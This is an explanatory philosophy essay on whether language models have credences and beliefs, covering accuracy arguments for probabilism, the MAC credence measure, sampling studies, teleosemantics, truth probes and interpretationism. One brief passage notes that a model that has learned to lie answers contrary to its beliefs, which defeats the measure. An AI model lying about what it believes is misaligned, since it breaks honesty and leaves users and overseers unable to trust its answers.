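A traditional argument that credences ought to be coherent is that incoherent ones expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) looks instead for a reason based on how well credences represent the world.

Joyce starts by distinguishing guesses from estimates. A guess is either right or wrong. If someone guesses that a baseball player will get two hits in the next ten at-bats, and the player gets three, the guess is as wrong as if the player had got ten. An estimate is better the closer it is to the actual number, and 3.27 hits can be a sensible estimate even though no player can get a fraction of a hit. Joyce treats full beliefs like guesses and credences like estimates of a truth value, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A credence of 0.9 in a true proposition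 is therefore more accurate than a credence of 0.6.

Hofweber and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier score, which a meteorologist proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It adds up the squared distances between credences and truth values:

$$BR(cr) = (v(p_1) - cr(p_1))^2 + \dots + (v(p_n) - cr(p_n))^2$$

where $v(p_i)$ is 1 if $p_i$ is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. We can compare the incoherent credences from the example with a coherent pair.

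| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.0625 + 0.1225 = 0.185 | 0.5625 + 0.4225 = 0.985 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases, so philosophers say that it *dominates* the incoherent pair. The model would need no information about p to work out that its credences could be more accurate.

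Geometry explains why this always happens. Each pair of credences is a point on a graph. If p is true, the perfectly accurate pair is (1, 0), and if p is false it is (0, 1). The coherent pairs lie on the line between these two points. The point (0.75, 0.35) is off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.70, 0.30). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving to that nearest point brings the credences closer to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the two credences add up to 1 + e, the move improves the score by e²/2 whether p is true or false. Here e is 0.10, so the improvement is 0.005.

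Joyce proves a more general theorem, which does not assume the Brier score. It covers every measure of inaccuracy that meets six conditions:

- Inaccuracy is never negative, changes smoothly as credences change, and grows without limit as credences move away from the truth values.
- It depends only on the credences and on which claims are true.
- Moving one credence closer to the truth, with the others fixed, always reduces it.
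- If two sets of credences are equally far from the truth on every claim, they are equally inaccurate, even if different claims are true in the two cases.
- If two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either.
- Compromises between two equally inaccurate sets are equally good if they are mirror images, one leaning towards the first set and the other towards the second.

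For any such measure, every set of credences that breaks the axioms has a coherent alternative that dominates it, meaning that the alternative is more accurate however the world turns out. But this leaves open whether coherent credences can be dominated too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), later theorems settle this question for measures that are continuous and *strictly proper*. A measure is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects their own credences to be more accurate than any others. For these measures, every incoherent set has a coherent alternative that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set.

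The argument also avoids the problem that the preface paradox raises for full belief, because an author can coherently be confident of each claim in a book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. If the author has a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 independent claims, coherence requires a credence of 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, that all of them are true, and therefore about 0.63 that at least one is false.

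### Objections to the accuracy argument

The result depends on how one measures inaccuracy. Suppose we add up the distances without squaring them. The pair (0.75, 0.35) then scores 0.60 if p is true and 1.40 if p is false, and (0.70, 0.30) gets the same scores. No pair does better in both cases, so the incoherent credences are not dominated.

Joyce's fifth condition excludes plain distance, because that measure makes the halfway point no better than the two ends. Joyce defends the condition by saying it would be absurd if raising one's confidence made one less accurate, and raising it again by the same amount restored the original accuracy. Plain distance never has that result. It violates the condition only because Joyce requires the halfway point to be strictly better than the ends, and his defence doesn't support that requirement.

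A better reason to reject plain distance is that trying to minimize it can lead someone to become certain without new evidence. If their credence in rain is 0.7, they expect an average error of 0.42 from keeping it (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), but only 0.30 from becoming certain that it will rain. With squared distance, the expected error is lowest at 0.7. The encyclopedia reports a similar but more general argument from Joyce's later work. If each coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some possible evidence, then no good measure should make a person with that evidence expect another set to be as accurate. Alan Hájek has criticized this argument, and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

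Even strictly proper measures can disagree about which credences are better. Suppose we square the distances but give p nine times the weight of not-p, as Joyce's conditions allow. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the pair (0.70, 0.30) scores 0.09 if p is true, which is worse than the incoherent pair's 0.0685. The coherent pair (0.74, 0.26) now dominates the incoherent pair, but it does not on the ordinary Brier score. If several measures are legitimate, a model with incoherent credences may have no single alternative that is better on all of them. Some philosophers respond by arguing that the Brier score is the only correct measure. Hofweber and colleagues use only that score, so the objection affects them only if that choice needs a defence.

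Ben Levinstein raises a different difficulty, which is that the importance of a claim can depend on how things turn out. Facts about a stranger's well-being matter much more to someone who will fall in love with that stranger than to someone who will never meet them. If the weights change with the facts, the measure is no longer strictly proper and the argument for probabilism fails. This would matter for a language model only if its training gave some truths more weight in some circumstances than in others.

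Accuracy can also conflict with evidence. Meacham discusses Easwaran and Fitelson's worry that an argument from accuracy alone may leave no room for norms about evidence. To see how a conflict could arise in the running example, suppose reliable evidence indicates that the chance of p is 75%. Then 0.75 seems the right credence in p, but every pair that dominates (0.75, 0.35) on the Brier score has a different credence in p. The sensible correction is (0.75, 0.25), which respects the evidence but scores 1.125 if p is false, worse than the incoherent pair's 0.985. So dominance shows that the incoherent credences are flawed, but it is a poor guide to correcting them.

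### Where the aim of truth enters

These theorems are about distances, and they support a norm only if the believer ought to be accurate. Joyce supplies this premise with the *norm of gradational accuracy*, which requires a rational person to try to hold credences that are, in their own best judgment, as accurate as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* points out that even opponents can accept that if accuracy is what makes credences good, credences ought to be coherent.

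Hofweber and colleagues use this premise to separate pretrained models from truth-trained ones. Suppose that in the pretraining text, 60% of the answers to "Is it the case that p?" and 55% of the answers to "Is it the case that not-p?" are "yes", because the two questions appear on different websites. The model that predicts this text best has MAC credences of 0.60 and 0.55. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.525 and 0.475, would raise the pretraining loss on each question by about 0.01, so the incoherent credences are the correct ones by the standard of pretraining.

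A truth-trained model is supposed to differ because its states aim at truth. But rewarding true answers is not the same as rewarding accurate credences. Suppose a model gets one point for a true answer and none for a false one, and the evidence makes p 70% likely. If the model answers "yes" with probability x, it earns on average

$$0.7x + 0.3(1-x) = 0.3 + 0.4x$$

which is highest when x is 1. The reward therefore favors a model that always answers "yes", and MAC would give that model a credence of 1. This reward is the plain-distance measure in another form, and under that measure incoherent credences need not be dominated.

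Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the aim of truth belongs to the model's internal states, which might represent p as 70% likely even though the model always answers "yes". If so, MAC does not measure those states. For Joyce's argument to apply to the credences that MAC assigns, training should reward the model for the right degree of confidence, for example by scoring its answer probabilities with the Brier score. Training that rewards only correct answers supports the norm against contradiction better than it supports probabilism.

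### What MAC can miss

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that MAC captures only *revealed* belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers. If a model has learned to lie, it answers contrary to what it believes, and MAC gives the wrong credence. Detecting the lie would require access to the model's beliefs apart from its text, which they doubt is possible.

MAC also assigns credences to pretrained models, which they argue generally have no beliefs. This is consistent with their argument, because they intend the ratio to measure strength of belief only in models that have beliefs. But MAC applies to any system that gives probabilities to words, including a simple program that counts which words follow which, so a sensible-looking MAC value is no evidence that a model believes anything.

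Wording is a more serious problem. Keeling and Street note that models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the two questions mean the same thing. MAC always begins with "Is it the case that", but the claim that follows can still be worded in many ways. "*Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*" and "*Puratchikkaaran* came out earlier than *Taal*" describe the same fact. If a model gives them MAC values of 0.9 and 0.2, it is unclear which value is its credence in that fact.

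The same problem affects tests of coherence. To compare a model's credences in p and not-p, an experimenter has to use two differently worded questions. If the values don't add up to 1, the model may have incoherent credences, or it may be responding to the wording. The experimenter could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street say this method would need its own explanation of why the result reveals a credence.

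The ratio also depends on temperature. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only ways of assenting and dissenting, and the ratio is 0.75 at a temperature of 1. It rises to 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.63 at 2. A credence should belong to the model, so it should not depend on a temperature the user chooses. Keeling and Street think that using the temperature from training, typically 1, solves this problem. They give similar advice about sampling methods that discard improbable words.

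Finally, a model can express confidence through the probabilities it gives to words or through what the words say. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. It might write "Cowboy Carter" with probability 0.80, or it might write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it" with probability 1. MAC uses only the probabilities of words and ignores what the words say.

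Hase and colleagues don't know whether a model expresses its credences in its word probabilities or in its text. They suggest that RLHF encourages models to state their uncertainty in words or leave it out, and report that RLHF can make word probabilities less well calibrated. Perhaps pretrained models express uncertainty through probabilities and fine-tuned models through text, but Hase and colleagues say this is hard to find out without an independent way of knowing what a model knows.

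### Models that can describe what they cannot sample

The distribution a model describes can be very different from the distribution of its answers. In a July 2026 study, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it answered B every time. But when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave the right proportions.

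They measured the error by *total variation distance*, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. Over five tasks, GPT-4o's answers had an average error of 0.52, while its descriptions averaged 0.03, whether it listed 20 example answers or stated the probabilities. Prompts that explained the bias or suggested a procedure for drawing at random barely helped. One reason is that the model also failed to produce random numbers. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

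The problem lies in the probabilities themselves, not in how words are sampled from them. On the 70/30 task, with the temperature set to zero, the logits of the two answers differed by 14.75, which at a temperature of 1 would make A about 2.5 million times as probable as B. Anyone who took the word probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence would conclude that it was certain of A.

Jang and colleagues then compared three smaller models with their pretrained versions. On average, the pretrained versions came closer to the requested distributions.

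| Model | Average error, pretrained | Average error, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

All three pretrained models failed on the two harder tasks, so fine-tuning seems to make an existing weakness worse, though Llama's tuned version did better than its pretrained one on a 70/30 task. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of training, the error rose from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference optimization and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. More training on text did not cause similar harm. A version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on code had an error of 0.168.

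The pretrained models saw three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models saw none, which weakens the comparison. To check whether this difference mattered, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the parameter changes from fine-tuning. Sampling got worse as they added more. The pretrained Llama model could also describe the distributions, with errors below 0.20 on all five tasks, so fine-tuning did not create that ability.

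Five newer and larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had similar trouble, with errors above 0.20 in 21 of 25 sampling tests but at most 0.05 in every description test. The models differed widely in how often they repeated one number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 every time it was asked for a random number from 1 to 100, while GPT-5.4 chose its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls.

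This does not directly refute MAC. An instruction to answer A 70% of the time is a request to act randomly, and a model can fail at that without being uncertain about anything. People are also bad at producing random sequences, and we don't conclude that they lack credences. But the study shows that fine-tuning can push a model's word probabilities towards 0 and 1 while the model can still state intermediate values in text. If the same happens with factual questions, MAC will overstate the confidence of fine-tuned models. That would be awkward for Hofweber and colleagues, because on their view fine-tuned models are the main ones that might have beliefs.

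Jang and colleagues' study also supports the worry about wording. They asked GPT-4o to answer survey questions as a person with a given background. With a fixed prompt, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the combinations of person and question. When they changed the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the background description, its answers varied much more. Changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect. A test that uses one phrasing can therefore make a model's answers look much more settled than they are.

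### Whether models have credences at all

Keeling and Street doubt that any method can yet measure credences in language models. A model asked how confident it is might have given a different number, so a single report is unreliable. Asking the model repeatedly and counting how often it gives each answer would be better, with the right temperature and sampling method, but nobody has explained why those frequencies should match the model's credences. Measuring credences by word probabilities has the problems of hedging and wording.

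They are also unsure whether models have credences to measure. Credences might be the best explanation of some abilities, such as keeping track of positions in a simulated room, but a model might do this using only statistical patterns in language. Researchers can train a separate program to use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. This suggests that the model carries information about truth, but that information might belong to a state other than belief. For example, the program would also work if the model somehow wanted true things more strongly than false ones. Even a belief-like state might mark claims only as true or false, without degrees of confidence.

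Keeling and Street conclude that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences. Joyce's theorem holds for any credences there are, so their doubts don't affect it, but those doubts do affect what we can conclude from a pair of MAC values such as 0.75 and 0.35. If the model has no credences, or its answers don't reveal them, those values show that its answers are inconsistent with one another, but not that the model violates probabilism.

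## Whether pretraining alone can give a model states that aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model's states should be judged by the purpose of its training, so a pretrained model's states are defective only when they make its predictions worse. This premise needs a theory of what a state is for, and philosophers of biology have developed one. Those who apply it to language models disagree about whether training on next-token prediction can give a state the function of being true.

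### What a state is for

On the *selected-effects theory*, the function of a body part is the effect that explains why animals still have it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Pumping helped past animals survive and reproduce and the noise did not, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that pumps badly is therefore defective, even if it makes the usual noise.

*Teleosemantics* uses the same idea to explain how a state inside an animal or a machine can represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and selection must have kept the state for that reason. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) gives the standard example of a frog that catches flies with its tongue. The brain state that triggers the tongue has the function of detecting flies, because catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. If a speck of dirt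 triggers that state, the frog has misrepresented the dirt as a fly, and this is an error even if the frog intends nothing.

Learning can give states functions within one lifetime, as natural selection does over generations. Training does something similar in a language model by adjusting the parameters so that states that lower the loss persist. A state's function is then the effect that explains why training kept it.

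A selected-effects theorist can accept that training sets the standard without accepting that the developers' reasons matter. In the earlier example of two identical models trained on the same encyclopedia for different reasons, training kept the same states for the same effects, so the two models' states have the same functions.

### Truth as a means to prediction

Some critics argue that language models have no beliefs because they are trained only to predict text. Emily Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" that joins words by their statistics without any model of the world. Shanahan argues that the mechanisms of a bare model cannot be sensitive to whether the sentences it predicts are true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that both arguments confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor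 may care only about returns and still have beliefs about how companies will perform, because those beliefs can help the investor earn returns. Similarly, telling truth from falsehood could help a model predict text.

Suppose a pretraining document contains a pupil's answer, "7 × 8 = 54", followed by the teacher's verdict, "right" or "wrong". If half of all such answers are right, a model that cannot multiply can do no better than give each verdict a probability of 0.5, which adds about 0.69 to the loss. A model that can multiply might give the actual verdict a probability of 0.99 and add only 0.01. Pretraining would favor the second model, although nobody designed the loss to reward arithmetic.

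Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, which can't be settled just by knowing that the models are trained to predict text. They cite evolutionary models in which misjudging the payoffs of an interaction is an advantage, and others in which selection favors creatures that form no beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues can accept all of this and still deny that pretrained models have beliefs. If truth matters only as a means to prediction, prediction remains the standard. The investor example doesn't refute this, because it starts with someone who already has beliefs. Assumptions are useful to investors too, so a state's usefulness does not show whether it is a belief or an assumption.

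### Whether animals would lose their beliefs too

The comparison with evolution is harder to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that humans are partly products of a process that maximizes genetic fitness, yet they track the truth in at least some domains. If the goal of a process set the standard for every state it produced, a false belief that led someone to have more children would be faultless. That is absurd, so the goal of a process cannot always be the standard for the states it produces.

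Natural selection rewards reproduction, but on the selected-effects theory the heart's function is its own contribution to reproduction, which is to pump blood. The same holds for representations. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that an animal may do well to raise many false alarms about predators, since missing one predator can be fatal. Each false alarm is still an error, even though the tendency to raise them helps the animal survive. By the same reasoning, a state in a pretrained model could have the function of encoding where Vienna is, even though training rewards only prediction.

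However, the two cases differ in a way that Hofweber and colleagues could use. The frog's fly detector helps the frog only when there is a fly, whereas a state about Vienna helps a pretrained model when it matches what people write, even where they are wrong. Someone could therefore hold that the state's function is to track what people write, without denying that animals have beliefs.

This difference is smaller for some kinds of text. The next line of a build log, the record a computer makes as it assembles a program, depends on whether the program worked rather than on anyone's opinion of it. Sports results and instrument readings are similar. The facts put pressure on a model that predicts such records in much the same way as they do on the frog, although a prediction that matched an error in the record would still count as correct. So pretraining might give a model truth-directed states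 about some subjects and not others.

### Where prediction might select for facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a cautious version of this view. They ask whether a model's states can refer to things in the world without a human interpreter supplying the reference. Following teleosemantics, they require that the states carry information about the world and were selected because they carry it.

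They think language models easily meet the requirement about information. A model has no direct contact with the world, but it learns from text written by people who do. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others.

The requirement about selection is harder to meet, since pretraining directly rewards only the prediction of tokens. Arguably, it can still select for facts, because there are far more ways to describe the world than there are facts to describe. Suppose a collection of text reports the locations of 100 cities, each in 50 different wordings. A model could memorize all 5,000 sentences, or it could store 100 locations and 50 wordings, 150 items in total. A model with limited capacity predicts better if it stores the locations separately from the wordings, so training should favor states that encode the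 locations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. Other researchers later found directions in its internal activity that encoded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. When they altered this activity to encode a piece as belonging to the other player, the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using the encoded board to make its predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the encoding has the function of tracking the board, and is wrong when it doesn't match the board.

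They expect this only in limited domains, because games have fixed pieces and exact rules and most writing does not. Othello is also an easy case because the board position follows from the list of moves, so a correct transcript can never conflict with the board. Othello shows that prediction can produce a model of the situation behind the text, but it doesn't show what happens when the text is false.

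*Belief states*, in a technical sense, raise the same issue. If someone secretly picks either a fair coin or a two-headed coin at random and tosses heads, the observer's belief state gives the two-headed coin a probability of 2/3, so the next toss has a probability of 5/6 of landing heads. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports an experiment in which off-the-shelf language models received long sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models, which are processes that pass through hidden states and produce symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. The experimenters then trained *linear probes*, simple programs that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to recover the belief state. For each sequence, they fitted the probe on 1,000 positions and tested it on 4,000 others, and the probes succeeded.

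A model might encode only the probabilities of the next symbol, so the experimenters compared the probe results with that alternative. Sometimes this comparison can't separate the two. In the coin example, each probability assigned to a coin corresponds to exactly one probability of heads, and the two are linearly related. The same is true of a process called Mess3, where the probes correctly detected nothing beyond next-symbol predictions.

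These belief states describe the process that produces the symbols, and they are not beliefs in the philosophers' sense. For ordinary text, that process includes people with mistaken opinions, so a model could track what a writer thinks about Vienna without having any state whose function is to represent Vienna correctly. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) is more sceptical of pretraining and argues that the internal states of pretrained models represent only how words occur together. Othello-GPT is difficult to describe in that way, because changing its encoding of one square changed its predictions as the rules of the game would require.

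Teleosemantics also creates a problem for Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that a pretrained model's states represent the world but deny that the states are defective when false. If a state represents the world only because its function is to carry accurate information about it, then accuracy is already a standard for that state. They could respond that some states get their content from others, as imagining a purple cow draws on what one knows about purple things and cows. But some of the model's other states would still have to represent the world by having that function, and accuracy would be a standard for them.

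A state can have accuracy as a standard without being a belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models have beliefs or any conception of truth. They compare a model's states to cells in the visual cortex, which represent edges without having any knowledge of them.

### Why fine-tuning might make the difference

In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call their argument from fine-tuning the most straightforward and their argument from pretraining more tentative. Feedback in pretraining depends on which token the writer used next, while feedback in preference tuning can depend on whether an answer is true.

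They illustrate this with a simplified case of direct preference optimization in which judges always prefer the more truthful answer. Training then strengthens whatever internal states help the model produce such answers. Those states persist because they carry information about the world, so carrying it becomes their function. A model that often makes things up can still have states with this function, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping.

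The example assumes that the judges can recognize the truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning instead directs a model's states towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. The same problem arises with raters who believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A defender can reply that the states persist because the raters are usually right, but this reply would also support pretraining, since writers are usually right too. Fine-tuning has a clear advantage only if its feedback depends on the facts more closely than ordinary text does.

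Coelho Mollo and Millière are less hopeful about cameras than Hofweber and colleagues are. The model CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, a task that requires associating images with words but sets no clear standard beyond matching them. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps but gets no further training on whether the robot succeeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that neither system's extra equipment lets it refer to the world, and that newer robot models are better candidates because their training rewards successful actions.

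On this theory, history determines function, so identical models can differ in what their states refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that has only been pretrained but, by coincidence, has exactly the same parameters as a fine-tuned one. The states that refer to something in the fine-tuned model because of its fine-tuning would refer to nothing in the pretrained model. Anyone who found it absurd that two identical models could differ in belief because of their developers' reasons may find this just as absurd.

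### Grindrod's objection

Grindrod agrees that pretraining gives a model no function that involves the world. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing would probably still become very good at predicting the next word, so success at prediction does not require any connection to the world.

This shows that a model can predict text without its states referring to anything, but not that this is always so. A network trained on Othello transcripts also received the moves only as symbols, yet it came to track the state of the board. If an artificial language describes nothing, a model trained on it has nothing behind the symbols to track. Ordinary text does describe a world, and whether a model's states are about that world depends on why those states persisted through training.

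Grindrod also doubts that fine-tuning can supply the missing function. People ask whether language models mean anything because their performance is so impressive, and pretraining accounts for most of that performance. GPT-3, released in 2020, beat earlier fine-tuned models on several language tasks without being fine-tuned itself. Grindrod argues that it would be odd if a comparatively minor procedure determined whether a model's states are about anything. He concludes that the words a model writes get their meaning from the public language they belong to. On this view, a model could write meaningful and true sentences without having any states that aim at truth.

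In a revised version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and reference to the world are separate matters. Simple animals have states that represent things, and a very capable system might have none. A small amount of training could therefore change what a model's states are for without much improving its abilities. They also report that models' abilities now increasingly depend on fine-tuning, which weakens the premise that fine-tuning is minor.

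Fine-tuning can also give a function to an ability the model already has. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any of them fly, and selection then kept them for flight. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) gives some reason to think that fine-tuned models reuse older parts in this way. It scores the truthfulness of a model's *attention heads*, the components that move information between words, and applies the scores to models descended from that model. For example, it uses scores from the language model Vicuna-7B to pick out truthful heads in LLaVA-1.5, an image-and-text model built on Vicuna-7B. The method mainly concerns whether output is faithful to the material the model is given, and faithful output can still be false.

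However, the selected-effects theory requires that selection kept a part because of what it does, not just that the part survived. In RLHF and direct preference optimization, training also penalizes a model for moving too far from its earlier behavior, so many states may persist because of that penalty rather than because they helped produce true answers. This supports Grindrod's objection better than the small contribution of fine-tuning to performance does. It suggests that fine-tuning could make truth a standard for the states it acts on while leaving many others as pretraining made them.

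### Four tests for a belief-like state

All these arguments depend on a model's history. Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria that depend on what its states now do. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way in which the model marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to write. The more fully such a representation meets the following four criteria, the more it resembles belief:

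- **Accuracy.** It mostly marks true sentences as true, at least on subjects where the model should know the answers.
- **Coherence.** It gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" opposite marks, gives rewordings of a sentence the same mark, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading it off sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers.
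- **Use.** The model relies on it as one relies on a belief. For example, if experimenters altered the mark on "75 is bigger than 50", the model might recommend the $75 record player as the cheaper one.

Earlier experiments show why accuracy and coherence alone are not enough. One group trained probes on sentences without negations to tell true from false. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that matched truth only in the original sentences.

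Another group trained probes without labels showing which sentences were true. The probes only had to give each sentence and its negation probabilities that added up to about 1 and were not both near one half. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30B. Their probes met the requirement almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, which is close to guessing. Most had learned to detect the word "not". Many properties besides truth are coherent in this sense. If most people believe a claim, most do not believe its negation, so a probe for popular opinion could also meet the requirement.

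Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly because it would let researchers find out what a model believes on subjects where nobody knows the answer. They cite weak evidence against uniformity. In one study, the pattern of activity that separated true from false sentences about cities changed when the sentences contained negations.

More recent results are more favorable. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria on models that write one token at a time. They applied linear probes, with controls, to the main stream of activity between layers and to single attention heads. Large models distinguished truth from falsehood well. Shifting a model's internal activity along a probe's direction reliably changed its behavior, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence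 was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard think they support belief on some standard theories, including a minimal form of functionalism, which identifies a state by what it does.

Their summary of the results doesn't compare pretrained and fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning creates belief-like states or whether they already exist after pretraining. Such a comparison would help answer that question but could not settle the dispute with Hofweber and colleagues. If a purely pretrained model met all four criteria, Herrmann and Levinstein would have good reason to say that it had beliefs, but Hofweber and colleagues could still say that its states had the wrong standard. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that looking inside a model can settle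 such questions, because they consider the methods too fragile. They would start from the model's behavior.

Requiring coherence for belief also changes what a contradiction implies about a model. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model first has beliefs and then ought to make them coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein treat some coherence as part of what makes a state belief-like, so a model that contradicted itself constantly would have no beliefs and could not be irrational. On their account, a model can be irrational only if it is coherent enough to have beliefs but still contradicts itself sometimes. A model with the moderate coherence that Mendozza and Søgaard found would fit that description.

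## The view that predictable behavior is enough for belief, and whose beliefs they are

Hofweber and colleagues look for belief in the purpose of a model's training, and Herrmann and Levinstein look for it in what the model's internal states do. *Interpretationists* think that behavior is enough to determine whether something has beliefs. Suppose a neighbor cancels a picnic, brings in the washing and takes an umbrella to the shops. The hypothesis that the neighbor expects rain and wants to stay dry predicts all three actions. For an interpretationist, having the belief consists in behaving in ways that such a hypothesis predicts.

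### Belief as a pattern in behavior

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best-known interpretationists. According to Wilder, a computer scientist, Dennett's interpreter assumes that an agent is at least somewhat rational and believes what it ought to believe, given its purposes, information and abilities. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the approach to language models in 2025. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes their definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

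Without the assumption of rationality, the view would be trivial because, as Wilder points out, any behavior fits some set of beliefs and desires if they are strange enough. For example, we could say that a program that prints random answers wants to print exactly those answers. The view also requires that attributing beliefs improve predictions. A clock is easy to predict, but attributing beliefs to it doesn't improve the predictions.

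Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to promote them. The view does not require consciousness, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasize in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*

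Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related view, on which believing something is like being an extravert. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but what makes them extraverts is how they tend to act and feel. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, includes conscious experiences among the tendencies that make up a belief. Since it is disputed whether an AI system could be conscious, he also defines *belief\**, which leaves consciousness out. A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets roughly these conditions:

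- It consistently says so when asked.
- It often says so when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies the claim or its obvious consequences, and rarely professes ignorance.
- It commonly draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives contrary evidence.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought models were probably stable enough to have beliefs\* about widely known facts, such as the capital of France.

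### When incoherence removes belief

On both views, a system needs some coherence to have beliefs. If a system's responses to one situation indicate nothing about its responses to another, we can't predict anything by assuming it is rational, and Wilder concludes that it can't really be described as having beliefs. A severely incoherent system is therefore arational rather than irrational. Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria lead to the same result, but apply to states inside the model.

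A model may be coherent about some subjects and not others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could believe that Paris is in France and have no belief about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. DeepSeek-R1 32B is an even clearer case of a model lacking beliefs about a subject, because it answered yes to nearly every question about a set of arguments. Assuming that it will say yes predicts its answers better than any hypothesis about its beliefs, so an interpretationist has no reason to attribute contradictory beliefs to it.

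On these views, training history matters only because it affects behavior. For an interpretationist, the two identical models whose developers chose the same encyclopedia for different reasons have the same beliefs, because they behave the same way. Schwitzgebel likewise holds that a believer's causal history doesn't matter, unless the believer couldn't have the right tendencies without it.

However, Hofweber and colleagues' standard of truth explains better than interpretationism why a small contradiction is a fault. A thoroughly incoherent system would have no beliefs, but it doesn't follow that a mostly coherent one ought to remove its last contradiction, which might only make the system slightly harder to predict. To call that contradiction irrational, an interpretationist needs a further reason, such as the scoring argument against believing both p and not-p.

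### Predicting 16 responses from one degree of belief

If a model believes something to a certain degree, that degree should affect everything it says and decides about the matter. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models for this in three domains:

- **Medicine.** The model read a patient's health and background information and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- **A game.** The model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf.
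- **Science.** The model read the description of a survey experiment and judged whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

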